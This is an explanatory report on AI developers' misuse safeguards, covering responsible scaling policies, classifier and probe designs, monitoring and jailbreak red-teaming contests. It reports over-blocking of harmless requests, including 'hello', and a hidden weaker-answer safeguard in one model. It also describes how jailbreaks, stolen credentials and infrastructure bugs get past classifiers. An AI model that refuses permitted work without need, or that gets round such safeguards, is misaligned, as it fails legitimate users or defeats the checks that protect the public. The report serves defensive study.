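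The idea is that a company can learn enough about a small number of known users to do without a filter designed for strangers. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to judge potential partners on their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their work was. By May 2025, it was manually checking whether each organization was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information.

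Attackers could exploit an exemption by posing as a legitimate customer or stealing a real customer's credentials. Anthropic considered both unlikely because it monitored exempt customers, watched for leaked credentials and imposed security requirements. But an attacker with stolen credentials would not need a jailbreak, so the safeguards on these accounts are no stronger than the customer's own security.

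The exemption may also make the public system safer. Scientists whose work the classifiers block can apply for access, so fewer skilled people have a reason to look for a jailbreak.

Under Anthropic's recommendations, a developer that could previously treat its staff as trusted users would have to treat them as potential attackers once its models reach the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic wants the developer to show that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The developer might have to restrict even its chief executive's access. Anthropic also warns that internal tools often have fewer restrictions than public products.

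### Who is trying to break in?

Each robustness requirement depends on the attacker the developer has in mind, because a safeguard that stops a lone student can be useless against an intelligence service.

Anthropic has always aimed its ASL-3 safeguards at people without state backing. In 2023, these included hackers, terrorist groups and industrial spies, but Anthropic excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Version 2.2 of its policy described the misuser more specifically, as someone with a basic scientific background, no specialized expertise, funding, and up to a year to spend. Anthropic compared what such a person could do with full access to the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023.

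Version 3.4 has a more formidable attacker at each of these thresholds:

- At CB-1, the developer should protect against individual users and relatively small teams.
- At CB-2, for novel weapons, even "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.
- At the threshold for automating AI research, the developer should protect against any user or team, including those backed by top-tier states.

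Anthropic expects the higher thresholds to require measures similar to those for CB-1, "but to a higher standard". The difference is larger than it sounds, because a beginner probably can't develop a universal jailbreak and has to wait for someone else to publish one, whereas a well-funded team can hire people to develop one and keep it secret. A state can have a whole department developing jailbreaks and is unlikely to report them for a reward.

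Anthropic's plans for CB-2 fall short of its recommendations. It promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to share the most worrying routes to harm with policymakers. It does not promise that these protections would stop a well-resourced team, or say that it expects to meet the recommended standard, as it does for CB-1. This matters less for now, because Anthropic has judged Claude Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2.

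The gap is more pressing for automated research, because Anthropic has announced that it has met that threshold. It recommends that a developer in that position be able to argue that even a state-backed team could not get significant help from its models in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about AI this advanced. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that safety and security could keep pace.

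One of Anthropic's plans for this threshold was to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026 for classifiers that guard against biological weapons. Anthropic hopes such testing will help it stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers. Better testers should make better safeguards possible. But outperforming several hundred bounty hunters only shows how good the testers are, and the safeguards might still fail against a state.

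### Jailbreaks or theft?

An attacker can also avoid the safeguards by stealing the model. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it explained why it worried more about jailbreaks than about theft, at least for the ASL-3 weapons threshold.

The revision narrowed Anthropic's security standard, which had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves the company had to guard against. The standard now excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic argued that the danger at this threshold came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. Only a few employees might be capable of stealing the model, so excluding them would not change the risk much.

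The argument is plausible on likelihood. Anyone with an internet connection can use a published jailbreak, but a thief who wants to give the public a model has to steal a closely guarded file, get it running and distribute it. In its safeguards report, Anthropic added that the thief would have to do this without the company noticing and shutting it down.

Anthropic's explanation is weaker on severity, because it does not compare the damage from theft with the damage from jailbreaks. Anthropic can often patch a jailbreak within ten days, but it can't patch a copy of the model on someone else's computer. The number of potential thieves also matters less than the number of people who end up with the model, since one employee could leak it to thousands. A rare theft could therefore do more damage than many short-lived jailbreaks. The timing is also grounds for suspicion, because Anthropic relaxed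 the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it.

### Other developers

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company's Safety Advisory Group considered the model's capability, the likely routes to harm, the evidence that the safeguards worked, and the risk that other companies' models already created. OpenAI's leadership then made the decision. The framework suggested several kinds of evidence, including how often red-teamers succeeded relative to the resources they used, but it set no passing score.

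In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind required a safety case for the general release of any model that reached one of the framework's thresholds. The case had to show that the company had reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body had to find it adequate before the release. For CBRN weapons, the threshold concerned help to "low to medium resourced actors", a somewhat broader group than OpenAI's novices.

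Both tests resemble version 3 of Anthropic's policy more than version 1. They require an overall judgment about risk, in which a successful jailbreak is one piece of evidence among many.

xAI, the developer of Grok, took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It would deploy a model if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This is refreshingly easy to check, and an outsider with the same questions could find that xAI had failed. But it is a weak requirement for persistent attackers, because they can ask again. If every rewording of a question had an independent 1-in-20 chance of getting an answer, an attacker would have a better than even chance within 14 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and some questions would stay blocked however often someone asked. Even so, a low average rate of answers does not show that a determined person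 would go away empty-handed.

| Policy | Assumed attacker | Evidence required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | Non-state attackers | Expert red-teamers fail to get significant help | Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance |
| Anthropic 2.2 (2025) | People with basic technical training and up to a year | Seven criteria, including red-teaming and fast repairs | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
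| Anthropic 3.4, CB-1 (2026) | Individuals and small teams | Strong argument that attackers can't jailbreak the model reliably and sustainably | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic 3.4, CB-2 (2026) | Well-resourced teams | The same, to a higher standard | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, High biology (April 2025) | Novices | Safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
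| Google DeepMind, CBRN (September 2025) | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Safety case that the risk is acceptable | Corporate governance body |
| xAI (August 2025) | None stated in the criterion | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | The company |

The evidence listed for Anthropic 3.4 is what it recommends to the whole industry. Its own promises are narrower.

### 500 hours and two days

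Suppose a skilled red-teamer works for 500 hours and finds a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to most questions about biological weapons. Anthropic patches it two days after learning about the jailbreak. Whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough depends on which version of its responsible scaling policy applies.

Under version 1.0, whether the jailbreak counts as a failure depends on when the red-teamer found it. If it was found during the tests before release, the model failed, because it gave experts what they were supposed to be unable to get. Anthropic would have to fix the problem and test again. But the policy called for only many dozens of hours of testing, so Anthropic could have tested for 100 hours, found nothing and released the model. If the jailbreak turned up later, the rule on patching would apply, and two days is well under half the length of a project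 that takes weeks or months.

The same flawed safeguards could therefore pass or fail depending on how long the testers kept testing. A company that wanted to release its model would have a reason to do only the minimum testing.

Version 2.2 removes some of that oddity, because Anthropic has to consider the jailbreak and the patch together. The 500 hours amount to only twelve and a half weeks of full-time work, while the policy's imagined attacker has up to a year. That attacker has no special expertise, though, and might never find what took a skilled red-teamer 500 hours. The greater danger is that somebody else finds the jailbreak and publishes it.

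In that case, the beginner has two days, which is probably too short if making the weapon requires advice over many weeks. Anthropic would then have met its standard, but it admitted that it could not be confident about this. Two days is long enough to ask dozens of questions, and a person might get a detailed plan quickly and carry it out without further help.

The standard can also fail because there are more attackers, even if none of them becomes more skilled. One person working 40 hours a week would find a jailbreak that takes 500 hours about every 88 days, so a two-day repair would leave the model exposed about 2% of the time. That is well below Anthropic's forecast of one day in every five to ten. If nine people each found and published a different jailbreak at that rate, and no two jailbreaks were available at once, the model would be exposed just over a fifth of the time, which is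 slightly worse than the upper end of the forecast.

Version 3.4 is the easiest to satisfy at CB-1. A jailbreak that takes 500 hours to find and lasts two days is difficult and not sustainable, so a developer could report it as evidence that its safeguards were working.

The same facts are much more worrying at CB-2. A team of five could do 500 hours of work in two and a half weeks, which is a minor expense for a program with millions of dollars. The team would also have no reason to publish the jailbreak or claim a bounty. Anthropic's two days begin only when it learns of the problem, so if its monitoring misses the team's conversations, the jailbreak could keep working for as long as the team needs it.

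## How do the safeguards work, and why is refusal not enough?

The first safeguard against a dangerous request is the model's training to refuse it. Refusals add almost nothing to the cost of running a model and can apply to any topic, but skilled people have repeatedly found ways around them. Developers have therefore added classifiers that check conversations from outside the model. They back these up with monitoring, quick repairs and, in Anthropic's case, a weaker model that answers blocked requests. Most of these safeguards also inconvenience harmless users, which limits how strict developers can make them.

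### Why refusal training is fragile

To teach a model to refuse, a developer trains it on example requests to decline the dangerous ones and answer the rest. Each example slightly adjusts the model's weights, until a refusal is the most likely reply to requests like the dangerous ones. The model learns a tendency to refuse, rather than a rule or a list of forbidden topics that it checks before answering. This tendency is usually strong for requests similar to the training examples and may be weak for unfamiliar ones.

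A developer can train a model on only so many examples, which can't cover every way of wording a request. This hardly matters for ordinary users, whose requests tend to resemble the examples, but an attacker can keep trying until they find a request that doesn't.

Refusal training also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released one underlying model in two forms in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners with fewer safeguards. If Fable 5's safeguards failed, members of the public could get the same information about hacking from it that partners can get from Mythos 5. A developer could try to keep such knowledge out of the model, but much of it is the same biology and programming that honest customers pay for.

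The developer also wants the model to be helpful, so it trains the model to follow instructions and to consider what users say about their circumstances. A toxicologist's questions, for example, can sound alarming without an explanation. Giving more weight to what users say about themselves makes the model more useful to the toxicologist, but also easier to deceive, because it usually can't check whether what they say is true.

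Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had no classifiers and little protection beyond its own refusals. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective attacks of the time, and the model blocked only 14% of them. Anthropic had deliberately picked strong attacks, and the model dates from October 2024, so this doesn't mean that 86% of ordinary malicious requests would succeed. But a model that fails this often can hardly meet a policy that requires robustness against determined attackers.

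### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's main addition to refusal training is a kind of classifier guard called Constitutional Classifiers. They are named after the *constitution*, a set of plain-language rules about which content to allow or block. The rules might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, clearly permissible, and those that could be permissible but were relevant to the threats it had in mind.

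Claude then helps turn the constitution into training data by writing many example requests and answers of every type, so Anthropic does not have to find thousands of real people asking about weapons. Anthropic varies the examples by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognize forbidden content in many forms. It also adds harmless questions from a contractor to teach the classifiers what to allow.

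Finally, Anthropic trains two classifiers on these examples. The input classifier checks the user's message, and the output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. With both in place, the share of the 10,000 jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%.

The classifiers work well even though they are also language models that learned from a finite set of examples. One reason is that a classifier has only one task and isn't trained to please the user, so an attacker has less to exploit. The attacker also has to get a useful answer that the classifier doesn't flag as harmful, and the tricks this requires can make the answer worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two jailbreaks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. A classifier is also easier to repair.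 When someone finds a new attack, Anthropic can change the constitution or the examples and retrain the classifier without changing Claude.

The first prototype of the classifiers refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. This increase was not statistically significant, so the true increase could be zero or somewhat higher than measured. The classifiers also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, a large increase that applies to harmless conversations too.

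### Judging the answer with the question

The first output classifier checked answers without the user's questions. This made harm harder to judge, because an answer's meaning often depends on the question. For example, "Yes, but use twice as much" could be about cooking or about a nerve agent.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one *exchange classifier*, which reads the user's message and then checks the answer in that context as the model writes it. This more than halved the rate at which human testers found serious weaknesses. But it needed 50% more computing than the old pair because it used a larger classifier to read every answer.

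The next design reduced the cost by using the expensive classifier less often. A smaller classifier, about a third of the size, screened every exchange and passed the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the larger classifier. Because a flag from the first classifier led only to a second check, it could flag exchanges more readily without annoying anyone.

If the larger classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses a third of a unit every time, and the larger one adds a tenth of a unit on average. The total is about 0.43 units, less than half the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. Cunningham and colleagues reported a larger reduction, a factor of 5.4 compared with their first exchange classifier, because they had also switched to newer models and made the software more efficient.

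In a two-stage system, an attack that gets past the low-compute first screen never reaches the better classifier. The researchers therefore set the screen to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal red-teaming data, even though this also sent many harmless exchanges to the second classifier.

### Probes on the model's internal activity

The biggest remaining saving came from using calculations that the protected model was doing anyway. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which the system normally discards after use. A *linear probe* multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

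p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* likens the information from a probe to Claude's gut intuitions. A probe takes so little computation because it is only a weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe for Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model used as a classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

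Training the probe is harder than using it. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score an answer before the model has finished writing it. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same paragraph about laboratory safety, and only one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards assigning a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful.

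Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting each token in training in proportion to *e* raised to the power of its harm score, so that tokens with higher scores count more. Training then barely penalizes a low score on the shared opening, even in the exchange that later turns dangerous, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. The heavy penalty is appropriate because a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer. They also averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens to make one odd word less likely to trigger a block.

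In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger exchange classifier. The system then decides using a combined score that weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a test on about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe and a classifier together did much better than either alone. Their scores agreed less than those of two ordinary classifiers, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

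Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its final answer. This is plausible, but a test on saved attacks can't show it, because the people who wrote them were presumably not trying to fool a probe. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the cost and the refusal rate of all four designs:

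| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first generation | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The researchers' headline figure, a 40-fold cut in computing, compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which used the most computing of the four. Compared with the first generation, the cut is about 29-fold. Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, so a company can no longer say that classifiers of this kind are too expensive.

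In the researchers' comparison, the final design refused about a third fewer real requests than the first-generation design, 0.05% compared with 0.073%. Anthropic describes a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the *increase* in refusals that it measured in a small sample with an early version. The two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one.

The 0.05% covers all refused requests, both harmful and harmless. Cunningham and colleagues measured it in December 2025 through a "shadow deployment" on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored real traffic without controlling what users received.

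### The layers behind the classifiers

A classifier that works during a conversation has to be fast and use little compute. Anthropic also checks conversations afterwards, when it can use slower and more accurate systems. This *offline monitoring* can't take back an answer, but it shows how often the classifiers miss something and how often they block harmless requests. It sometimes reveals a new jailbreak, which Anthropic can then fix.

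Checking one conversation at a time isn't enough. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts. To connect those tasks, the company has to keep conversations for a while. Since the release of Fable 5, it has by default kept all requests to its most capable models, and their answers, for at least 30 days.

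Many businesses disliked this, especially in regulated industries, where some had been using Claude on the condition that Anthropic kept none of their data. Anthropic designed an alternative that keeps the records in the customer's cloud storage. Automated systems search them for signs of misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff. OpenAI had already announced a system for monitoring without keeping customers' prompts, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

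Anthropic planned to introduce its alternative in phases from the fall of 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that, until the alternative is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no data retention. The classifiers still check these customers' conversations, but Anthropic goes without a layer that it has called necessary. This may be a reasonable risk when the customer is a large bank, but Anthropic has also seen criminals use stolen business credentials, and it says these thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring.

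Developers can also act against individual accounts. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that it could look more closely at users who repeatedly set off its classifiers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company now charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. These charges make trial and error a little more expensive. A biologist may also be charged for a request that the classifier blocked by mistake, although Anthropic limits the charges to the subjects where such mistakes are least common.

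Other layers help Anthropic find and fix jailbreaks. Its bug bounty gives anyone who finds a universal jailbreak a reason to report it instead of selling or publishing it. Anthropic also works with specialist firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations and then train a classifier to block them. In its research, this worked well against attacks similar to the original and less well against different ones. In 2025, Anthropic aimed to make these fixes within days to weeks, depending on how serious the threat was.

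Instead of refusing a blocked request, the Fable models can pass it to a less capable Claude model, which Anthropic calls a *fallback*. Biology requests go to Claude Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking go to Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice that the model has changed. The switch is automatic by default in Anthropic's apps, but developers using its programming interface have to set it up themselves.

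The fallback makes a mistaken block less harmful, because a harmless user still gets an answer from a good model. A malicious user also gets an answer, but from a model that is less able to help them and has its own safeguards. This works only if the substitute is weak enough in the relevant subject. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, it judged that the model's improved ability in biology called for classifiers like those on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that the riskier biology requests to Opus 5.5 now go to Opus 5 as well.

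### 50,000 blocks a day

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% produces a lot of false positives when a company has many users. To illustrate with invented volumes, suppose a company handles 100 million exchanges a day, 100 of which are truly dangerous. If its classifiers refuse 0.05% of all exchanges, they block 50,000 a day. If they catch 90 of the dangerous ones, only about 0.2% of the blocks are correct, and the classifiers stop about 555 harmless exchanges for each dangerous one.

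These classifiers catch nine out of ten dangerous exchanges and let through about 99.95% of harmless ones. But nearly all of their blocks are mistakes, because harmless exchanges outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one. Catching the ten dangerous exchanges they miss each day would barely change that proportion. For half of the blocks to be correct, the company would have to reduce mistaken blocks from almost 50,000 a day to 90, or less than one per million exchanges.

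A single block is therefore very weak evidence against a user, and if a company banned people after one block, almost everyone it banned would be innocent. Repeated blocks would be much better evidence if mistaken blocks happened at random. A harmless user who sent 100 messages would then have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being blocked three or more times.

But the mistakes fall repeatedly on people whose work sounds dangerous. If one exchange in 200 were about biology, and all the blocks fell on those exchanges, biology users would have 10% of those exchanges blocked while almost everyone else noticed nothing. A virologist might set off the classifiers every morning, just as an attacker would. To tell the two apart, the company has to know something about who they are. Anthropic exempts vetted customers, which helps, and now has verification programs for security teams and life scientists.

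How much the ten dangerous exchanges that the classifiers miss matter depends on whether they come from the same person. Ten different people would get only one answer each, but if one person with a universal jailbreak gets all ten, the classifiers have failed against the user they are meant to stop, even though they still catch 90% of dangerous exchanges.

### Fable 5's safety margin

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer sets the score at which the system blocks the exchange. A lower cutoff catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block many requests that it thought were probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a *safety margin* and made it much larger than in any earlier release.

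Because of the margin, a request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a dangerous one is less likely to pass by accident. The margin also makes some jailbreaks less useful, though a universal jailbreak would still reach everything. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the requests in the margin, which Anthropic blocked as a precaution and which probably wouldn't have helped them do harm.

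At its release in June 2026, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic defends this as a way to let people use the model for everything else while the company worked on a more precise classifier. It says that waiting for that classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company also had good reason to be cautious, because its tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

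Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, reported that less than 5% of sessions set off the safeguards on average. Users clearly noticed the new safeguards, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many requests and the new safeguards covered more subjects.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" made the system switch to a weaker model, although the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. In *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a scientist who models diseases complained that Fable 5 had switched models after he typed only "hello!" Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI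 researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

The angriest complaints concerned a safeguard that users couldn't see. When Fable 5 detected certain requests about developing advanced AI, it was supposed to give a weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Attackers can't easily test their way around a hidden safeguard, but a classifier that makes mistakes will also give some innocent people bad answers, and they won't know to complain or ask another model. Anthropic apologized within two days of the release and made the restriction visible.

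Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards at first became stricter. A reported bypass led to the model's temporary suspension in June, and Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in early August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. People could now use Fable 5 to understand their symptoms, interpret laboratory results or study biology, and it became more useful to doctors and nurses.

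The 85% figure is good evidence that the new classifier is less of a nuisance, but almost no evidence about safety. Dangerous requests are so rare that the total would hardly change if the new classifier missed every one of them. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests, but it did not report how many were missed before or after the change.

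Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development because it continued to send requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Better training data may not solve this problem, because in these fields the same request can come from a scientist or an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Scientists also developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

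The next model in the series had fewer false positives in cybersecurity as well. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that they fell by 60%, partly because the company decided to let users search for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. So at least some of the improvement came from changing what the classifier was supposed to block, not from making it more accurate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that the newest version still sends many biology and cybersecurity requests to weaker models.

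## What has red-teaming of the safeguards found?

Skilled testers have found a way past the safeguards of nearly every model they have seriously attacked. But the best-protected models have become much harder to break, at least in the subjects that worry their developers most. One government team needed about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Other companies' models still fail quickly, sometimes to a search that costs less than $100.

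In some published tests, red-teamers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, while in others every model failed. These results conflict mainly because the testers defined success differently and worked under different conditions.

### How to test a safeguard

A serious test of safeguards has to show whether a determined person could get a model's help with a whole project, such as making a nerve agent, and not only whether the model refuses a single question. To run one, the organizers need skilled attackers, a list of questions, a way of grading the answers and a definition of success.

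Most attackers in Anthropic's tests are outside participants in a bug bounty. They all get the same list of forbidden questions about weapons, usually eight, and look for a single technique that makes the model answer every one. The fixed list prevents testers from claiming success with a question that was easy or not very dangerous.

Grading jailbreaks is difficult because a jailbroken model may appear to cooperate but give nothing useful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards. They used language models to turn that model's answers into a checklist of important details and score each new answer against it. An answer passed if it earned at least half the score of the model without safeguards.

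The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since half of the details might not include the ones a weapon-maker lacks. The rubric measures how much of the model's knowledge the attacker extracted, not whether the instructions would work in a laboratory. Capability red-teaming is needed to establish how dangerous that knowledge is.

Anthropic pays participants for successful attacks. The top reward in the tests Cunningham and colleagues describe was between $25,000 and $35,000. Anthropic later changed the rules to pay more for techniques that got the model to answer more questions in greater detail. It also gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, which improved the attacks they submitted.

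The organizers still have to decide how many questions a technique must get the model to answer to count as universal. Cunningham and colleagues share the usual definition, which requires only a majority. They call an attack a *high-risk vulnerability* if it gets passing answers to at least six of the eight questions, but their headline claim is about attacks that get passing answers to all eight.

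### Anthropic's first two contests

Anthropic ran its first large contest on a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that produced detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. Anthropic paid for the contest and ran it through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties.

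This result is less impressive than the number of hours suggests. A developer can always make a safeguard more robust by making it block more, and this prototype was too strict for practical use. The 3,000 hours also averaged only about 16 per person, or two working days. Many people working that long test a system broadly, but they may miss a technique that takes one person several weeks to develop.

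In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model and spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

Anthropic concluded that only one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. It considered a second participant's technique borderline, because they had to supply parts of one answer and substantially adapt the technique for some other questions. The other two participants' techniques did not meet its definition. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

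The distinction between universal techniques and others is useful if the main danger is that somebody publishes a technique for others to copy, since one that needs constant adjustment is harder to pass on. It matters much less if the person who finds the technique also wants to make the weapon. All four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, whether or not their techniques counted as universal.

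Some of the conditions favored the attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real weapon-maker would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have repaired them in a real product. But a real attacker would not have to stop after seven days.

The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader properly would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions, and regraded the work of two participants who had stopped one question short.

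### Four designs under attack

Anthropic later ran similar contests on the four classifier designs described in the previous section. Cunningham and colleagues reported these results:

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
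| Small classifier, then larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Participants attacked the final design for an estimated 1,736 hours. One found a high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours, but nobody got passing answers to all eight questions.

The rates fall with each new design, but they are based on very few successes. If the final design had been no better than the two-classifier design before it, 198,000 attempts would still have produced at most one high-risk vulnerability nearly half the time. Even at the first generation's rate, this would have happened about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together give firmer evidence of progress, with eight high-risk vulnerabilities in almost a million attempts, less than half the first generation's rate.

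For the last two designs, Anthropic also raised the contest's top reward, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants more help in understanding what it wanted. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the newer designs may be better than the comparison suggests.

The four attacks against the first generation that got every question answered took 27 hours on average, by the participants' own estimates. The one attack that did so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The average participant spent far less time, 16 hours on the prototype and 11 hours on the public demonstration. Many of those participants may have stopped long before they had a realistic chance of winning.

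In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third design, which uses two classifiers, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty participants had found no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions, so participants in a large, well-paid contest can miss universal jailbreaks that better-equipped people can find.

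In the tests, Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the infrastructure around the classifier could act as jailbreaks, because even a perfect classifier offers no protection if a faulty connection stops it from working. A company therefore has to test the whole product as customers receive it, as well as the classifier on its own.

### Fable 5 before its release

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 mainly for help with cyberattacks, and the results were good. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* gives figures from the model's system card:

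- In a public bug bounty, participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and two that worked only for specific tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and more dual-use.
- A private bounty received 2,000 submissions, none of which contained a successful jailbreak.
- The firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware with Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, behind Fable 5's safeguards. It failed.

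The ransomware test is the most realistic of these because the testers had to produce something a criminal would want. But 20 hours is short, since bounty participants needed an average of 27 hours to beat the first-generation classifiers.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organizations and Anthropic's own staff also tested Fable 5's safeguards, spending thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which the statement defines as a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities.

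Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks for Fable 5, and thought that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

This is Anthropic's summary of other people's work, so outsiders can't tell how many hours each group spent or what access it had. It is still more informative than the bounty alone, because government specialists are probably better attackers than the average bounty hunter.

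### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has spent years attacking models from most of the leading developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work there, Davies roughly measured robustness by how long the team's experts took to find a universal jailbreak. They took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

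That is roughly a fortyfold increase, although seven hours is still only about one working day for an expert. The two times are also not quite comparable, because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, and the ten minutes did not include the time somebody had spent inventing it. The second model presumably required new work.

On the other hand, Davies said that his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. If the team's methods had improved by the second test, the increase from ten minutes to seven hours would understate how much stronger the safeguards had become.

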